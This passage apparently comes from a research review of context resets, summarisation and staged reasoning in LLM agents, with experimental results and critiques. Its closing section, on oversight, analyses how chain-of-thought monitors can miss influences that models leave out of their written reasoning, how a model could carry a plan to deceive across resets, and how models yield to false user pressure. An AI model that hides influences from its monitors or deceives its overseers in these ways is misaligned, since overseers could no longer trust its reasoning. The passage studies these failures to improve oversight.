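A related test helps to explain how an agent can know its goal and still fail. The agents had to buy low-emission stocks for 32 steps and then switch to maximising profit. When newer models took control ten steps after the switch, they usually invested new money for profit but did not sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited, which the new goal also required.

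In the first takeover test, Menon and colleagues compared a prompt that explicitly included current holdings in the budget with one that did not. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow the goal with the vaguer prompt but followed it consistently with the explicit one. Most other models improved slightly or not at all. So part of GPT-5-mini's apparent goal drift came from uncertainty about what the instruction covered.

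The researchers also changed the goal partway through a run. After the models had traded for profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept trading for profit, while the thinking version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal. Because the researchers edited the original prompt without announcing the change in a new message, the test doesn't show whether a reminder just before the next decision would have worked. Each setting had only ten runs.

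### Asking a model to ignore false text

If old text misleads a model, the simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested this remedy and several stronger ones. In the "ordinary reset", the user asks the model to ignore the earlier conversation, but all of it stays in the context.

In each conversation, the user argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, first mildly and then more forcefully. The experiment tested seven models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of 500 questions, for a total of 14 pairs of model and question set. Shnaidman counted a pair as restored if its accuracy and answer probabilities returned almost to what they were without the pressure.

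| Remedy | Earlier conversation | Pairs restored |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to ignore it | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| User withdraws the claim | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| System message warns about the claim | Kept | 2 of 14 |
| Ask the model to verify its answer | Kept | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary | Replaced | 11 of 14 |
| Reconstruction of the facts of the task | Replaced | 12 of 14 |
| Deletion or truncation | Removed | 14 of 14 |

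Full recovery after deletion is unsurprising, because the model's input is then almost the same as in the comparison without pressure. The summary and reconstruction results are more useful, because they show that a state carried forward can often keep the task without the false claim.

The strict test also misses partial recovery. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B gave the wrong answer a probability of 93.3% under pressure and 11.3% after the request to ignore the pressure, close to the 7.6% without pressure. On harder academic questions, the request lowered the probability from 95.7% to only 35.6%, compared with 8.4% without pressure.

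In the five pairs where the pressure had the most lasting effect, the wrong answer's probability returned to normal only when Shnaidman removed all of the false text. It stayed 46 percentage points above normal when the full conversation remained, and 28 points above normal when Shnaidman removed the two more forceful stages of the argument but left the mild suggestion.

Adding correct evidence worked much better than asking the model to ignore the conversation, even though all the false text remained in the context. Average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%, and the model chose the user's wrong answer on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%. As in Serval's experiments, the correction came from an oracle, since the evidence was based on the benchmark's answers. The context also contained the model's earlier replies, so the experiment cannot separate the influence of the user's claims from the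 model's tendency to repeat itself.

### Detecting drift and then resetting

Halo tries to intervene only when reasoning becomes unstable. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, base its detector on attention entropy, which is low when the model concentrates its attention on a few earlier tokens and high when it spreads attention widely. The software averages the entropy over all layers and attention heads and converts it into a drift rate for each token:

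drift rate = −2.5 + 0.85 × average attention entropy

The rate is positive when the entropy is above about 2.94. The software keeps a running sum of the rates and triggers a reset when the sum reaches a threshold, which was 5 in the main experiments. The model then summarizes the progress it considers verified, the software removes the old reasoning, and the model continues from the question and the summary. Halo therefore both resets the context and restates the task and the state.

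At an entropy of 3.2, each token adds 0.22 to the sum, so 23 such tokens in a row would trigger a reset if the sum starts at zero. But the published formula sets no lower limit on the sum. At an entropy of 0.8, which Li and colleagues give as a normal level, each token subtracts 1.82. After 100 such tokens, the sum is −182, and a reset would then take about 850 tokens at an entropy of 3.2. A long confident passage could therefore delay the reset when the reasoning later goes wrong.

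The researchers compared Halo with other ways of using extra computation. Tree of thoughts explores several branches of reasoning, AdaCoT chooses worked examples to suit the question, and CoT-Valve controls the length of the chain. The table gives results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on olympiad-level mathematics (Omni-MATH) and a long-context benchmark (RULER).

| Method | Omni-MATH | RULER | Tokens compared with an ordinary chain |
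|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 12.5% | 18.2% | 1.00 times |
| Majority vote of ten chains | 15.8% | 21.4% | 2.15 times |
| Tree of thoughts | 21.3% | 25.7% | 3.50 times |
| AdaCoT | 21.5% | 25.1% | 1.45 times |
| CoT-Valve | 40.2% | 65.8% | 0.85 times |
| Halo | 42.7% | 76.4% | 1.29 times |

Li and colleagues emphasise that Halo scored three times as high as AdaCoT on RULER. The closest competitor, CoT-Valve, came within 2.5 points of Halo on Omni-MATH and used about a third fewer tokens. None of the baselines resets at fixed intervals, so the comparison can't show whether the detector helps or whether any regular reset with a summary would do as well.

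The figures also conflict. In a second set of results on Omni-MATH, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scores 76.8% with an ordinary chain and 83.4% with Halo. With the same Halo settings, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores 56.8% in one table and 49.7% in another. The size of Halo's advantage is therefore uncertain.

An example from the same work shows the risk of letting the model decide what is verified. The task is to find the smallest positive whole number *x* for which log<sub>2</sub>(*x*² − 4*x*) is greater than 5. This requires *x*² − 4*x* − 32 to be positive, and the roots of that expression are −4 and 8. Halo's summary gives them as about −4.47 and 8.47 and labels them verified progress. The model still reaches the right answer, 9, because 9 is the next whole number after both 8 and 8.47. If the question had asked for the exact boundary, the reset would have carried forward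 a wrong value and removed the working that could have revealed the error.

### What to include and who can supply it

A reminder has to contain the information the model needs to correct its mistake. Reminding the agent that inherits a drifted portfolio to "maximise profit" adds nothing, because its prompt already includes that goal. A better reminder would list the stocks that no longer suit the goal and tell the agent to sell them. Menon and colleagues did not test such a reminder, but it would address the step their agents missed.

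Different parts of this reminder can come from different sources, and each can help bring the model back to its task or the current state. The software that runs the agent can repeat the user's original request exactly. The trading account can provide the current holdings, just as a file system can show what a file contains and a test suite can show which tests fail.

Much of the state in a reasoning problem can't be looked up in a database, such as whether a half-finished proof is sound or whether a rejected approach deserved another try. The model can list its own findings, as it does in InsightReplay, but it then repeats any that are wrong.

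A system also has to protect the source of its reminders, because a model may follow a false reminder. Menon and colleagues placed a user message stating the opposite goal directly after the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the developer's goal in every run, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and the non-thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely did.

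## When does a context reset do harm?

A context reset does harm when the next stage needs something that was left out of the state carried forward. In experiments, resets have helped some runs that were going wrong and harmed others that were going well. Agents that weren't trained to manage their context often did worse with resets than with their full history, while trained agents usually did as well or better with resets.

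A reset removes old errors and clutter, but it may also remove facts, failed attempts and the reasons behind earlier decisions. The loss is small when a line or two can hold everything the next stage needs, as in a running sum or a list of unrelated multiplications, but other tasks can't be summarized that briefly.

### What a half-finished proof would lose

Suppose a model has to prove a claim about every whole number *n*. It splits the proof into twelve cases, numbered 0 to 11, by the remainder when *n* is divided by 12. When its context fills up, it has finished cases 0 to 4, given up on an attempt at case 5 and started case 7. Along the way it has learned three things:

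- A result it proved in case 4 holds only if *n* is divisible by 4.
- Its argument by induction failed in case 5 because one step needs *n* to be even.
- Its work on case 7 relies on a bound that it has assumed but not yet proved.

The summary "cases 0 to 4 done, the rest open" is accurate, but a model that continues from it may retry the failed induction in case 5. Adding "induction failed" to the summary could make the model avoid induction in case 8, where *n* is even and the argument might work. If the summary records the result from case 4 without its condition, the model may use it in case 6, where *n* is never divisible by 4. If the summary records the bound from case 7 as a fact, the finished proof will have a gap.

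A longer summary could include all of this, but the model would have to predict which details it will need for the remaining cases. The number of such details also grows with the proof, until a summary that includes them all is nearly as long as the working it replaces.

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of States*, observed similar losses in diagnosis, where an agent gathers evidence to find the cause of an illness or a computer failure. In long histories, agents lost track of their progress, repeated the same tool calls and returned to explanations that earlier evidence had ruled out. A model can therefore lose track of a failed attempt even when no reset has deleted it. *Graph of States* addresses this with a graph that links each hypothesis to the evidence for and against it, so a rejected hypothesis stays on record with the reason for its rejection. A summary of the proof would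 also need to record what was rejected and why.

### How much loss can a reset afford?

In the invented 500-step chain with a rising error rate, four resets stopped helping once each lost the correct state more than about 22% of the time. That limit depends on how often the model resets. When error rates are small, the chance of finishing without an error is roughly *e* raised to minus the sum of the error rates. Over 500 steps, the starting rate of 0.001 contributes 0.5 to this sum, and the rise of 0.00001 per step contributes about 1.25. Dividing the chain into *k* equal stages cuts the second part to about 1.25 ÷ *k*. If each of the *k* − 1 resets has a probability *q* of losing something essential, then

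success ≈ (1 − *q*)<sup>k−1</sup> × *e*<sup>−0.5 − 1.25 ÷ k</sup>

break-even *q* ≈ 1 − *e*<sup>−1.25 ÷ k</sup>

| Stages | Steps in each | Success if resets lose nothing | Break-even loss per reset | Success if each reset fails 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 17% | no resets | 17% |
| 2 | 250 | 32% | 47% | 31% |
| 5 | 100 | 47% | 22% | 38% |
| 10 | 50 | 53% | 12% | 34% |
| 50 | 10 | 59% | 2.5% | 5% |

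Frequent resets keep the error rate lower, but the more resets there are, the less loss can be tolerated at each one. If each reset fails with probability *q*, the best number of stages is roughly the square root of 1.25 ÷ *q*. That is five stages when *q* is 5%, and about eleven when *q* is 1%.

The probability of loss also depends on how many items the next stage needs. If a summarizer drops any given item 1% of the time, it loses a running total at 1% of resets, so resetting would help with a sum. In a proof with 30 separate conditions and open questions, it loses at least one of them at 26% of resets. That is above the break-even point for five stages, so resetting would do harm.

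This calculation treats every loss as fatal, though a forgotten dead end usually only wastes time. But if the model needs a whole stage to discover that an approach fails, and the summary doesn't mention the attempt, the model could repeat it in every stage and never finish.

### Clearing a program's memory

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of reset. Its 68 data-analysis tasks are based on notebooks from Kaggle, a data-science competition site. Each task is a conversation of about 33 turns in which the agent writes and runs code, and the tables and variables it creates remain available in later turns.

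The tasks require the agent to use earlier states as well as the latest one. In one analysis of Netflix's markets, the agent must answer a question at turn 24 about the current top markets, but with the scores from turn 12, before it applied a penalty to them. Across the five models, accuracy was 44.4% on requests that set up something new and 22.2% on requests to return to an earlier version. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 48.45% over all tasks. The most common errors occurred when the agent did sound work from a wrong earlier result.

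In the reset experiment, the researchers cleared GPT-5.4's code environment once during each task. This deleted its variables and computed tables, but the model could still read the whole conversation, including its earlier code. The researchers then compared its accuracy on the remaining turns with its accuracy on the same turns in an ordinary run.

| Accuracy without a reset | Effect of the reset |
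|---|---|
| 0–30% | Slight improvement |
| 30–70% | Slight improvement |
| 70–100% | Substantial harm |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a reset can clear a corrupted state but also destroys useful work. This is plausible, because an agent that has to rebuild its tables may correct one it had damaged. But chance could also explain part of the result. The researchers grouped tasks by their score in the ordinary run, then measured the change from that score. Even without a reset, tasks that scored low through bad luck would tend to score higher on a second attempt, and tasks that scored high through good luck would tend to score lower. Running each task twice without a reset would show how much of the effect this explains.

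The result is also weak evidence about clearing reasoning text. Delethink removes all but a short piece of the model's earlier reasoning, while this experiment kept all the text and removed the results of running the code. If the agent had misunderstood a user's definition, the misunderstanding would still be in the conversation, and the agent could rebuild the same wrong table from it.

### Keeping the documents and dropping the reasoning

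DR-DCI makes the opposite choice. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DR-DCI*, built this system for questions whose answers are spread over several documents in a large collection. The agent retrieves batches of documents into a workspace, then searches and compares them with ordinary terminal commands. If it gets stuck, the software can clear its context as follows:

1. The agent gives an answer and a confidence score.
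2. The software checks for two conditions: the score is 70 or lower, and the agent says that it can't determine the answer or lacks evidence.
3. If both hold, the software keeps the documents and discards the conversation and reasoning.
4. A new agent receives the original question and the documents and tries again.

On the 830 questions of the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark, 49 runs with GPT-5.4 nano met both conditions. None had a correct answer at first, but 17 did after the second attempt. Overall accuracy rose from 71.20% to 73.25%, and total cost from about $35 to $39.

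The second condition matters because it excluded every run with a correct answer that a reset could lose. Another 127 runs had low confidence but still gave a definite answer, and 27 of those answers were right. In a pilot, resetting runs indiscriminately turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Resetting the 127 runs might still help if it fixed more answers than it broke, but it could lose some of the 27 correct ones.

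The researchers also removed parts of the main system, without the reset, on a sample of 100 questions.

| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 82 |
| All documents retrieved at the start | 79 |
| Previews of new documents in a shuffled order | 76 |
| No previews of new documents | 72 |
| No searching across documents | 40 |

The last result suggests that keeping the documents helps mainly because the agent can search them again with a new idea in mind, whereas a summary would contain only what the first agent thought was important. In the 49 reset cases, the workspace held on average about half the documents needed for the answer.

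These tests do not separate the benefit of dropping the reasoning from the benefit of trying again. A fairer test would give the original agent the same extra budget to continue with its reasoning intact, and give another agent a fresh start with no documents.

### Compaction in coding agents

Coding agents have a similar advantage, because their edits remain on disk when the software shortens their history. They can reread the files and run the tests instead of trusting a summary. An agent can also keep a progress file, a note of finished and remaining work that it reads after a reset. Like any other summary, though, the file is limited to what the agent chose to write.

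Compaction usually happens when the context is nearly full, which may be in the middle of a subtask. In *AutoCompact*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to choose the moment itself, for example after finding a bug and before starting the repair. The agent writes a summary of its findings, the state of the code and the remaining actions. The software replaces the old history with this summary and keeps the original task unchanged.

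The untrained model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely compacted early even when given instructions for doing so. The researchers had a stronger model correct three kinds of mistake as it worked: compacting at the wrong time, leaving necessary facts out of the summary, and ignoring the summary afterwards. An agent that ignores the summary might repeat a search whose result is already there, so even a good summary doesn't guarantee a good next step. The researchers trained the agent on 1,052 corrected runs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only successful repairs.

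The researchers compared it with several other methods on two sets of real software problems. One of the other methods, *CompactionRL* (2026), also uses reinforcement learning but compacts only when the context reaches a set length.

| Method | When it compacts | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-PolyBench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Never | 30.4% | 19.5% |
| Fixed compaction, untrained | At 16K tokens | 28.8% | 18.6% |
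| CompactionRL | At 16K tokens | 32.7% | 19.8% |
| AutoCompact, corrected runs only | When the agent chooses | 32.2% | 21.7% |
| AutoCompact, with reinforcement learning | When the agent chooses | 39.6% | 24.5% |

Fixed compaction lowered the untrained model's score on the first test by 1.6 points, or about eight of 500 problems. AutoCompact gained 9.2 points, but its reinforcement learning also trained the model to write better repairs, so compaction doesn't explain the whole gain. To measure compaction's share, the researchers ran the same trained model but ignored its compaction commands. It solved fewer problems this way, especially on small budgets. This control may somewhat favour compaction, because a model trained to work from summaries is trained less on long histories.

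The researchers also compared the methods at equal cost by stopping each run when it reached a fixed limit, from $0.10 to $4.00 per problem. The trained agents beat the untrained model with its full history at every budget. A full-history agent with the same amount of reinforcement learning would be a stronger baseline.

### Folding away a subtask

An agent can also separate the work on a subtask from its main context. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) treats this approach, sliding windows, retrieval and compaction as different rules for choosing which part of the accumulated text a model sees. Context folding is one such rule. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, describe it with two actions, called branch and return:

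1. The agent works on the main task and keeps its plan in the main thread.
2. When it reaches a subtask that needs many searches or file reads, it opens a branch and writes instructions for it.
3. In the branch, it can still read the main thread, and it adds its searches and reasoning below.
4. When the subtask is done, it returns a short message with the outcome.
5. The software removes everything else in the branch, and the agent continues the main thread with only that message added.

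The branch starts with the agent's earlier plans and reasons, so those aren't lost. The reset can do harm when the branch returns to the main thread, because any failed searches or doubtful evidence are lost unless the branch's message mentions them.

The experiments used Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from 2025, and allowed every method in the table up to about 327,000 tokens in total. The single context could hold all of them at once, while the summary and folding agents could read only about 32,000 at a time.

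| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Single long context, untrained | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Summaries, untrained | 38.6% | 48.8% |
| Folding, untrained | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Single long context, trained | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries, trained | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, same type of training | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, extra training rewards | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Without training, folding lost about six points on both tests, and summaries lost more. Folding lost some of those points because the agent used it badly. The untrained agent finished only 78.1% of its coding runs within the context limit, partly because it did too much work in the main thread. After training with the extra rewards, which penalised crowding the main thread and straying from a branch's subtask, it finished 96.2%.

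When trained the same way as the single-context agent, the folding agent did slightly better on one test and slightly worse on the other. With the extra rewards it led on both, by only three problems out of 500 on coding and by 12 questions out of 150 on BrowseComp-Plus, which could partly be chance. The methods had the same token limit, but the best folding agent made 96.5 tool calls per coding problem, compared with 55.4 for the trained single-context agent. As with Delethink, shorter contexts may have helped by letting the model keep working for longer.

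### Leaving the input outside the context

Recursive Language Models go further and keep even the user's input out of the main context. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, designed the method for inputs that may be far longer than a context window:

1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model sees only a description, such as the length and a short excerpt.
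2. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces.
3. The code can call a language model on each piece, so a short loop can start thousands of calls.
4. The results stay in variables, and the main model sees only a short excerpt of anything the code prints.
5. The model repeats these steps until it stores a final answer.

This kind of reset deletes nothing, since the model can always reread the stored text. However, each call contains only what the code passes to it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar idea to reasoning. The model solves a subproblem in a new context, and only the answer returns to the context where the subproblem arose.

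The researchers tested the method with GPT-5 on questions about large code repositories (CodeQA) and on two tests that require information from nearly every line of the input (OOLONG) or nearly every pair of lines (OOLONG-Pairs). The table gives the average cost per question in brackets.

| Method | CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the input in its context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
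| Compaction | 58.0 ($1.31) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Recursive Language Model | 62.0 ($0.11) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

The recursive method scored highest on all three, but it cost about three times as much as plain GPT-5 on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs. For the same money, plain GPT-5 could have answered each OOLONG question three times and taken a vote. On CodeQA, some inputs were too long for plain GPT-5's context window.

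The comparison with compaction is also uneven. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, wrote the summaries, while the recursive method used the stronger GPT-5 mini for its calls. The OOLONG-Pairs inputs had only 32,000 tokens and fit in GPT-5's 272,000-token window, so the compaction agent probably had nothing to compact, and its score there is not evidence that summaries lose information.

A second test used GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of reasoning problems made up of subproblems that depend on one another.

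| Method | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| Recursive Language Model | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 50.6% |
| The same, with hints on dividing the problem | 32.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 65.6% |

Performance improved overall but fell sharply in mathematics and computer science. These losses disappeared when the researchers told the model how to divide the problems, so poor divisions seem to have caused much of the harm. The gains in logic and chess may come more from the Python session, since a program can search through moves or possibilities without further model calls.

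A small replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), found more cases of harm. It tested two open models on 20 questions from each of two tests. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the input directly, 60.0% with the recursive method, and 55.0% when the calls could start further calls. DeepSeek v3.2's score rose from 0% to 42.1%, but that gain is doubtful because its baseline answers were often right and scored zero for being in the wrong format.

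On an easier test, both models always found a fact hidden in a long text when they read the text directly. With the recursive method, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 85%, and to 70% with the second level of calls, while the average time per question rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one failure, DeepSeek was asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in the text and replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and unrelated to the text.

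## Does staged reasoning make a model easier to oversee?

Staged reasoning makes it easier to see what text passes from one part of a model's work to the next, but that text may be false or omit something that influenced the model. In a 2023 experiment, answering parts of a question in separate contexts reduced hidden influences but also lowered accuracy. Later work found that models can leave important influences out of their reasoning even when they need that reasoning to reach the answer, and that a model can accept a misleading report from the one before it.

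### The argument and its assumptions

The case for stages as an aid to oversight has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Each stage is short enough for an overseer (a person or another model) to inspect.
2. A later stage depends only on what it receives.
3. An overseer who reads the carried state therefore sees everything that matters for the next stage.

Suppose a model writes 32,000 tokens in eight equal stages and passes a summary of at most 500 tokens from each stage to the next. If the argument holds, the overseer has to read only the seven summaries, which total at most 3,500 tokens, instead of all 32,000.

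Each stage is short, but a run may have far too many for a person to read. MAKER's million-move run took more than three million calls. Step verifiers can check more stages than a person can, but they miss some errors. Inspecting a few runs may not help much either, since Hägele and colleagues found that a model's errors can differ from one run to the next.

The second premise holds for text that the software removes, but the next stage usually receives more than a summary. It often gets the original question, and a coding agent can also read files that earlier stages changed. Every stage also runs on the same network, so a bias or unwanted goal acquired in training is present in each stage without passing through the summary.

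### Factored cognition and process supervision

The hope that smaller pieces of reasoning would be easier to supervise predates reasoning models. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that built tools for reasoning with language models, defines the term as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought considers this a prerequisite for making a model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise.

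Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) contrasts two ways of training and judging a system. Outcome supervision rewards good final results, while process supervision judges whether each step is the right thing to do. If someone asks whether iron supplements would help them, a process-based system might clarify the question, find studies, discard those that are irrelevant or badly designed, and combine the rest. A person can judge each step without waiting to see whether the advice worked.

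Ought argues for process supervision because it can work where results arrive too late to learn from, as with forecasts over several decades, and because it avoids rewarding a system for gaming the measure of success. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea through the writer Holden Karnofsky, who cited Ought but mainly credited the researcher Paul Christiano. The post says the idea is now also called MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval".

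Dividing a task into stages is not enough for process supervision. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess. It has separate networks that appear to represent the position, predict what happens next and evaluate moves. But training adjusts all of them together to win games, so people may not be able to interpret their internal states.

Delethink and InftyThink+ also reward every stage based on the final answer. The state they carry between stages is ordinary text, which is easier to read than MuZero's state, but training reinforces whatever text helps the next stage, even if a person would find it incomplete. For example, the model trained with InftyThink+ may have come to rely on features of its own summaries that other readers would miss.

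Ought expected pressure to train whole systems on one measure, because doing so will almost always improve that measure, even though the system loses parts that people can interpret separately. Process supervision has worked well in mathematics, where OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable. OpenAI said it was unknown how far the result would extend to other fields.

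### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether dividing a question makes the written reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to the model's actual reasoning. They used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. They compared three methods:

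- Chain of thought: the model reasons and answers in one context.
- Chain-of-thought decomposition: the model writes subquestions and answers them, all in one context.
- Factored decomposition: the model writes subquestions, answers each one in a new context, and then answers the original question from the collected results.

To answer whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, factored decomposition uses one call to find when The Shins formed (1996) and another to find when Paramore formed (2004). Neither call is given the original question.

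The researchers measured faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning, had the model rewrite the rest, and checked whether its final answer changed. If it didn't, the model might have been ignoring its reasoning. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The researchers never saw the model mention the suggestion in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy came from an influence that the reasoning left out.

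| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Change in accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | −21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | −29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | −9.2 points |

Separate contexts seem to have caused the improvement in the last column, since writing subquestions in a single context made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion. The model was still somewhat vulnerable with factored decomposition, perhaps because the suggestion could still affect which subquestions it wrote and how it used the results. In a third test, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was "A", and the three methods resisted this bias about equally well.

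Factored decomposition also lost much of the benefit of reasoning. With worked examples but no reasoning, the model scored 79.7%. Chain of thought raised that by 6.3 points, and factored decomposition by only 2.1. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that no one could answer without the original context, then repeated them.

The inserted-mistake test is harder to interpret than the suggestion test because a model that notices the mistake and corrects it will usually keep its answer, which lowers its faithfulness score. The reasoning models that von Recum and colleagues studied recovered from most inserted errors, so they would score badly on this test even though correcting errors is useful.

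The experiment used only one model, which is now old. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* that even with this method, each subproblem may still depend on something the model never mentions. In an earlier experiment they describe, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman, even after the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason.

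Their remedy uses a context reset:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model lists the pieces of information in the question that the explanation did not credit.
3. The second model removes those pieces from the question.
4. The first model answers the shortened question in a new context.

The researchers tested this on multiple-choice questions that included a hint towards one option, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options". They measured the correlation between how much each piece of information affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

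| Model | No remedy | Instruction to ignore the user's opinion | Removal and a new context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |

This supports a narrow version of the second premise, since information cannot influence a stage that never receives it. Removing the text worked better than asking the model to ignore it, as in Shnaidman's experiments on false claims. The researchers tested this on about 100 questions per model, chosen because the hint had changed the answer, so the gain on ordinary questions is probably smaller.

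The method also doesn't reveal why the model gave its first answer. It produces a new answer that fits the explanation better. This helps when the hidden influence is a hint or a job candidate's gender, but it could do harm when the model relied on a relevant fact that it didn't mention.

### Answering without the question

Delethink repeats the question in every chunk, so the carried text need not contain everything the model uses. *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that removes the question after the model has reasoned about it. The model reads the question and writes a chain of thought of 50 to 150 tokens, then has to predict the answer from that chain alone.

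The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy from before training:

reward = ln P(correct answer | trained model's chain) − ln P(correct answer | frozen model's chain)

Each model assigns the correct answer a probability based on its own chain. If the trained model gives it a probability of 0.6 and the frozen one gives it 0.2, the reward is ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.1. A penalty for text that is unlikely under the original model discourages private codes.

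For example, when the model had to add fifteen numbers before training, it listed them and gave a wrong total. After training, it added them in steps, such as 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133. The researchers also trained models the same way but let them see the question when they answered.

| Task | Before training | Trained, question visible | Trained, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
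| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| Word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

A short text can therefore contain enough information to answer many questions, although hiding the question lowered the MMLU score by 13 points. These models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and wrote very short chains, so the result may not apply to the long chains that models write today.

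Viteri and colleagues then damaged the chains, for example by deleting tokens or replacing characters. On ARC, the models that could not see the question lost 25 percentage points more than those that could. On addition, there was almost no difference. The researchers take the larger losses as evidence that the models rely more on the chain. But those losses follow largely from the design, because a model that can still read the question has another way to reach the answer when its chain is damaged.

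The trained chains also helped other models, including the much smaller and older GPT-2, predict the answers. This makes it unlikely that the chains are written in a private code. However, a chain that states the right answer would help another model just as much as one that derives it. The addition results are more convincing, because the untrained model almost never found the total and the trained chains show the working.

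Viteri and colleagues make a similar distinction and do not claim that the chains are fully faithful. Their method ensures that the text is sufficient for the answer, but the model could still work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it.

### Influences the text leaves out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found that four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families sometimes did not reveal their reasoning on tasks they could not solve without writing. These cases are exceptions to a common reply to worries about faithfulness, which is that a model must reveal its reasoning when it needs to write to solve the task.

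They compared how often a model gave a certain answer when the prompt included a fact, such as a patient's sex, and when it did not. From this they calculated the smallest share of those answers that the fact must have influenced:

minimum share influenced = (rate with the fact − rate without it) ÷ rate with the fact

If a model reaches a diagnosis 50% of the time with the fact and 30% without it, the fact influenced at least 40% of the diagnoses reached with it. A monitor that reads the chains behind those diagnoses should find the fact's influence mentioned in at least 40% of them. The researchers counted a chain as necessary only if the model gave the answer less than 1% of the time without a chain.

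On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never mentioned either influence. Using a patient's sex in a diagnosis may be good medicine, but a monitor reading the chains could miss a harmful influence for the same reason.

This can happen because a model may need to write out one part of a task but not another. In an example from Bürger and colleagues, a model might need several steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then account for the patient's age in a single pass through the network. A stage boundary would force the model to write down the converted values, because the next stage needs them, but not to mention age. Even if the software hid the age from later stages, it could still affect them through a summary that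 listed "thyroid disease likely".

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable when the behaviour itself needs many consecutive passes, though they have not shown this. Resets might help with such cases. Unless the model could form the same complicated plan to deceive a user again after every reset, some trace of the plan would have to appear in the carried state or in a file.

One proposal would use this effect deliberately by warning the model shortly before certain messages are deleted, so that it has to restate anything it still needs. Developers would then train the model on its successful runs, which should favour reasoning that survives deletion because the model wrote it down again. The proposal is untested, and its proponents expect only a small effect from the amount of training they could run. It also would not remove a goal that the model had already acquired. To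 test the proposal, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with deletions and one without, and compare how often each mentions a planted hint that changed its answer.

Developers can also train models specifically to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that when researchers had made models' reasoning harder to monitor, further training substantially restored monitors' ability to read it. The paper also found that this training improved predictions of safety-related behaviour in models that had not been degraded.

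### When the summary misleads

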